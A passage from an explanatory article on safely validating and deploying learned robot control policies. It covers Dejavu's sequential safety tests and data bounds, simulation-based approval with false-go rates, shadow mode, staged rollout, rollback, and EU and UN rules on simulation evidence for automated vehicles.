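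The bound uses the same betting principle as the sequential tests for real trials, so the team can check it after every batch of data. The calculation doesn't use the simulator, so an inaccurate simulator may produce candidates that need more data or fail the test, but it doesn't raise the chance of approving an unsafe one.

### How much data Dejavu needs

Tangri and Calliess derive two bounds on the average number of trajectories a candidate needs to pass:

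$$N_{\text{low}}=2\ln\frac1\alpha\;\max\left(\frac1\kappa\Big(1+\frac{\sigma^2}{s^2}\Big),\;\frac{\Gamma}{s}\right)$$

$$N_{\text{high}}=4\left(\ln\frac1\alpha+\ln\kappa\right)\max\left(1+\frac{\sigma^2}{s^2},\;\frac{\Gamma}{s}\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the allowed probability of error, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of $X$. The slack $s$ is the distance between the adjusted cost limit and the average of $X$. The range $w$ is the largest value $X$ can take, $\Gamma$ is $w$ minus the adjusted cost limit, and $\kappa=(w+\Gamma)/(2\Gamma)$.

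Suppose the error level is 0.05, the adjusted limit is 0.2, and $X$ has an average of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The slack is then 0.1. The range of $X$ depends on the cap on the weights. If a trajectory's cost is at most 0.5, a cap of 2 gives a range of 1, and a cap of 20 gives a range of 10.

| | Range of 1 | Range of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| $\Gamma$ | 0.8 | 9.8 |
| $\Gamma/s$ | 8 | 98 |
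| $1+\sigma^2/s^2$ | 5 | 5 |
| Lower bound on trajectories | 48 | 587 |
| Upper bound on trajectories | 100 | 1,178 |

The difference comes from the range, since the slack and standard deviation are the same in both columns. With a large range, a rare trajectory could have a very high weighted cost, so the test needs more data to show that such trajectories are too rare to matter. A candidate that behaves much like the current policy can use a low cap, which keeps the range small.

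The lower bound applies to Dejavu itself, but the upper bound applies to an idealised version that knows the slack and the standard deviation in advance. The actual method may therefore need more data.

### Repeated updates

A team that updates its policy many times needs to limit the chance that any of the updates is unsafe. Dejavu divides a fixed error budget among all future tests. Half goes to testing candidates to replace the first policy, a sixth to testing candidates to replace the second, then a twelfth, and so on, so the shares never exceed the budget however many updates follow. When a candidate passes, the share assigned to its test is reused for later tests. In the experiments, the budget was 7.5%, with another 2.5% for the possibility that the first policy was already unsafe.

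High-confidence policy improvement, which Philip Thomas and colleagues proposed in 2015, also uses data from the current policy to judge a candidate. According to Tangri and Calliess, the amount of data must be fixed in advance, and the guarantee covers only one test at a time. With a 7.5% error level per test, 20 independent tests of unsafe candidates have up to a 79% chance of approving at least one.

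Tangri and Calliess compared the two methods on three simulated tasks, with 20 seeds each. A second simulator stood in for the real world, with different motor strengths, masses and damping in two tasks and more slipping in the third. Dejavu stayed within its error budget on every task. The older method was also safe, but its policies barely improved. A method that learned directly in the second simulator earned the highest rewards but often deployed policies that broke the cost limit.

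### The limits of Dejavu

The method needs a safe policy to start with, and that policy's actions must overlap with the candidate's. If the current policy never approaches the tray fast, its data contain no evidence about fast approaches. A controller that always takes the same action in the same situation has this problem with any candidate that acts differently. The invented team would need to add some safe randomness, with known probabilities, to its hand-written controller's actions before using the method.

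Tests can need a lot of data even when the policies are similar. In the experiment with a simulated running robot, the range was about 272 and the cost limit was 5. The lower bound implies that a candidate in the first test needed an average cost below about 2.9 for the expected number of trajectories to stay within the maximum of 1,024. A whole series of tests on this task used about 9,600 trajectories of 1,000 steps each, which is nearly the number of placements the invented arm makes in a month.

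Dejavu also limits only the average cost. A limit of one collision in 10,000 placements is technically an average, but checking it takes a lot of data. If each collision counts as a cost of 1 and the candidate never collides, checking the limit takes at least about 60,000 placements with the smallest useful range. With the experiments' cap on weights, about 2.7, it takes at least 163,000, or 16 months of production.

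The cap can also make the test too lenient. The guarantee assumes that no weight reaches the cap, in which case the weights average exactly 1. In the experiments the average weight was between 0.80 and 0.98, so the program cut some weights and could have underestimated the candidates' costs. The deployed policies still met the safety target, but only in simulation. Like N-SCORE, the method requires independent trials and conditions that don't drift.

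### Approving policies from simulated stress tests

Jang and colleagues address the case where a team has only simulated evidence. Their method first searches for the conditions under which a policy begins to fail, such as high sensor noise combined with long delays. A small neural network then predicts the policy's risk of failure from a few numbers that summarise the results. The researchers measure the network's errors by comparing its predictions for about 500 other policies with those policies' simulated outcomes, and they use the errors to set a safety margin. The method approves a policy if the predicted risk plus the margin is at most 5%. It rejects the policy if the prediction alone exceeds 5%, and otherwise abstains and leaves the fallback controller in charge.

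In the experiments, the policies controlled a simulated paper machine and a simulated chemical plant called the Tennessee Eastman process, not robots. The false-go rate measures how often an approved policy failed in further simulation.

| Conditions | False-go rate |
|---|---|
| As stated in the contract | 4.4% |
| 10% mismatch | 7.2% |
| 30% mismatch | 19.4% |
| 30% mismatch, with regular recalibration | 9.2% |

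Under the stated conditions, the next-best method had a false-go rate of 8.6%. The rate rose to 16.4% when the researchers removed the option to abstain. An unnoticed 30% mismatch more than quadrupled the rate, even though neither the method nor the policies had changed. The exact figures don't apply to robot arms, and Jang and colleagues describe their guarantee as relative to the simulator. But the increase from the mismatch shows why a team has to keep checking whether conditions still match those in its contract.

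The guarantee keeps the chance that a policy is both approved and unsafe to at most 10%, but a larger share of the approved policies can be unsafe. If the method approved 20 out of 100 policies and 10 of those 20 were unsafe, it would still meet the guarantee, although half of its approvals would be wrong.

The calibration also assumes that the new policy is a typical member of the same group as the other 500, so it doesn't cover a checkpoint picked for its unusually good scores. Few robotics teams have 500 independently trained policies to calibrate with. A 5% failure rate would also be far too high for the invented arm's collisions.

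### Shadow operation

Jang and colleagues recommend shadow mode before deployment, in which the policy receives live sensor data and computes commands while another controller moves the machine. For the invented arm, a week in shadow mode would show whether the commands arrive on time, whether the camera images are unlike those the policy was trained on, and where the policy would act very differently from the current controller.

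Shadow operation can't show what would happen after the policy's own mistakes, because the other controller keeps the arm in its usual situations. It could also miss a policy that freezes at the start, just as Cowling's recorded demonstrations missed one. Dejavu goes further by estimating the candidate's cost from the current policy's actions and their costs, but only where the two policies' actions overlap.

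### Widening use in stages

After the supervised test, the hypothetical team could increase the number of placements in stages. The table includes only full-speed placements by the same policy, assuming no collisions.

| Stage | Placements so far | Upper confidence bound on collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised test | 124 | 2.4% |
| A few hours a day, with an operator nearby | 1,000 | 0.30% |
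| Full production, with daily checks | 10,000 | 0.030% |
| Normal operation | 30,000 | 0.010% |

At full production, the team needs about three months to collect enough real-world evidence that the policy meets the collision requirement. Until then, the team has to assume that collisions may be more common than the requirement allows, and keep the fence and the force limits that make them harmless.

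The size of each step should depend on how much damage a collision could do. After 1,000 placements without a collision, the collision rate could still be as high as 0.3%, because the upper bound is roughly three divided by the number of placements so far. At that rate, the next 9,000 placements could include about 27 collisions. If the team only doubled the total at each stage, each new stage could include about three.

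European vehicle law also widens use in steps. Since 2022, the EU has allowed driverless vehicles for specific uses but has capped registrations at 1,500 a year for each vehicle type. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) is a step toward lifting this cap, beginning with automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself in a designated area. The speed limit there is 30 km/h, and the system must avoid hitting anything in its path.

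### Monitoring and rollback

The team can detect a rise in common failures from daily counts. The invented arm makes about 333 placements a day, so if it normally misplaces 2% of parts, it will misplace about seven a day. An alarm set at 15 misplaced parts a day would go off by chance on about one day in 300. If the rate rose to 5%, the alarm would go off on about 70% of days, and the chance of it going off within two days would be about 90%. Collisions are too rare for daily counts to reveal a rise, so the team should stop the arm and investigate after each one.

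Some changes are known in advance. The European Commission's rules for valet parking require the operating manual to include a process for assessing planned changes to the conditions of use. The manual must also define everyone's role and name the people responsible. For the arm, such an assessment would mean testing a sample of a new supplier's parts before the first delivery reaches the production line.

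Rollback means returning to an earlier controller, and it works only if the team has kept that controller ready and decided what will trigger the switch. In DEPLOY-RL's simulated plants, the fallback takes over within one control cycle. An arm holding a part halfway over a tray needs more care, because the old controller may never have started from that position. The arm should first stop, and the team should practise the handover before release. If the team updates the policy, the old version should keep running while the new one goes through the checks.

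### Rules on simulation evidence for automated vehicles

The EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 allows vehicle manufacturers to use simulated tests, particularly for scenarios that are difficult to test on a track or road. Manufacturers must state what the simulator covers, show that it is valid for the scenario in question, and report how well its results correlate with physical tests. Simulation cannot replace the required physical tests, and the approval authority must conduct or witness a minimum set of them. After approval, manufacturers must collect data on safety incidents, report them, and update vehicles where necessary.

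On June 24, 2026, a UN agency adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). Manufacturers must ensure that their virtual testing tools meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026). A proposal from two weeks before the vote would require them to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). The rules also require manufacturers to monitor and report how the vehicles perform in use (Xinhua, *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role*, 2026).

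The UN rules centre on a safety case instead of a single score. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an article by the law firm Sidley, describes a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to go on the market. A safety case for the invented arm would have to include the reasons why 30,000 simulated trials are relevant to the real workshop, as well as the fact that none of them ended in a collision.

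*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey, likewise treats agreement between simulation and reality as only part of the evidence, because the conclusions also depend on the requirements, the choice of scenarios and any untested conditions. The survey cites the robotaxi developer Waymo, whose published method for testing collision avoidance ties its scenarios and acceptance criteria to a defined objective.

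*Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) reviews five approaches to judging simulations and finds that all of them rely largely on what manufacturers report about their own tools, with few ways to verify it independently. Verification is harder still when the simulator comes from a supplier that cannot share its test data. The paper also points out that the approaches assess single models, while a vehicle simulation combines many, and that physical data for checking the whole combination are often unavailable. A robotics team that buys a simulator with a ready-made model of its arm has a similar problem on a smaller scale. It can ask the supplier for validation data, but it still needs matched real trials with its own gripper, parts and trays.
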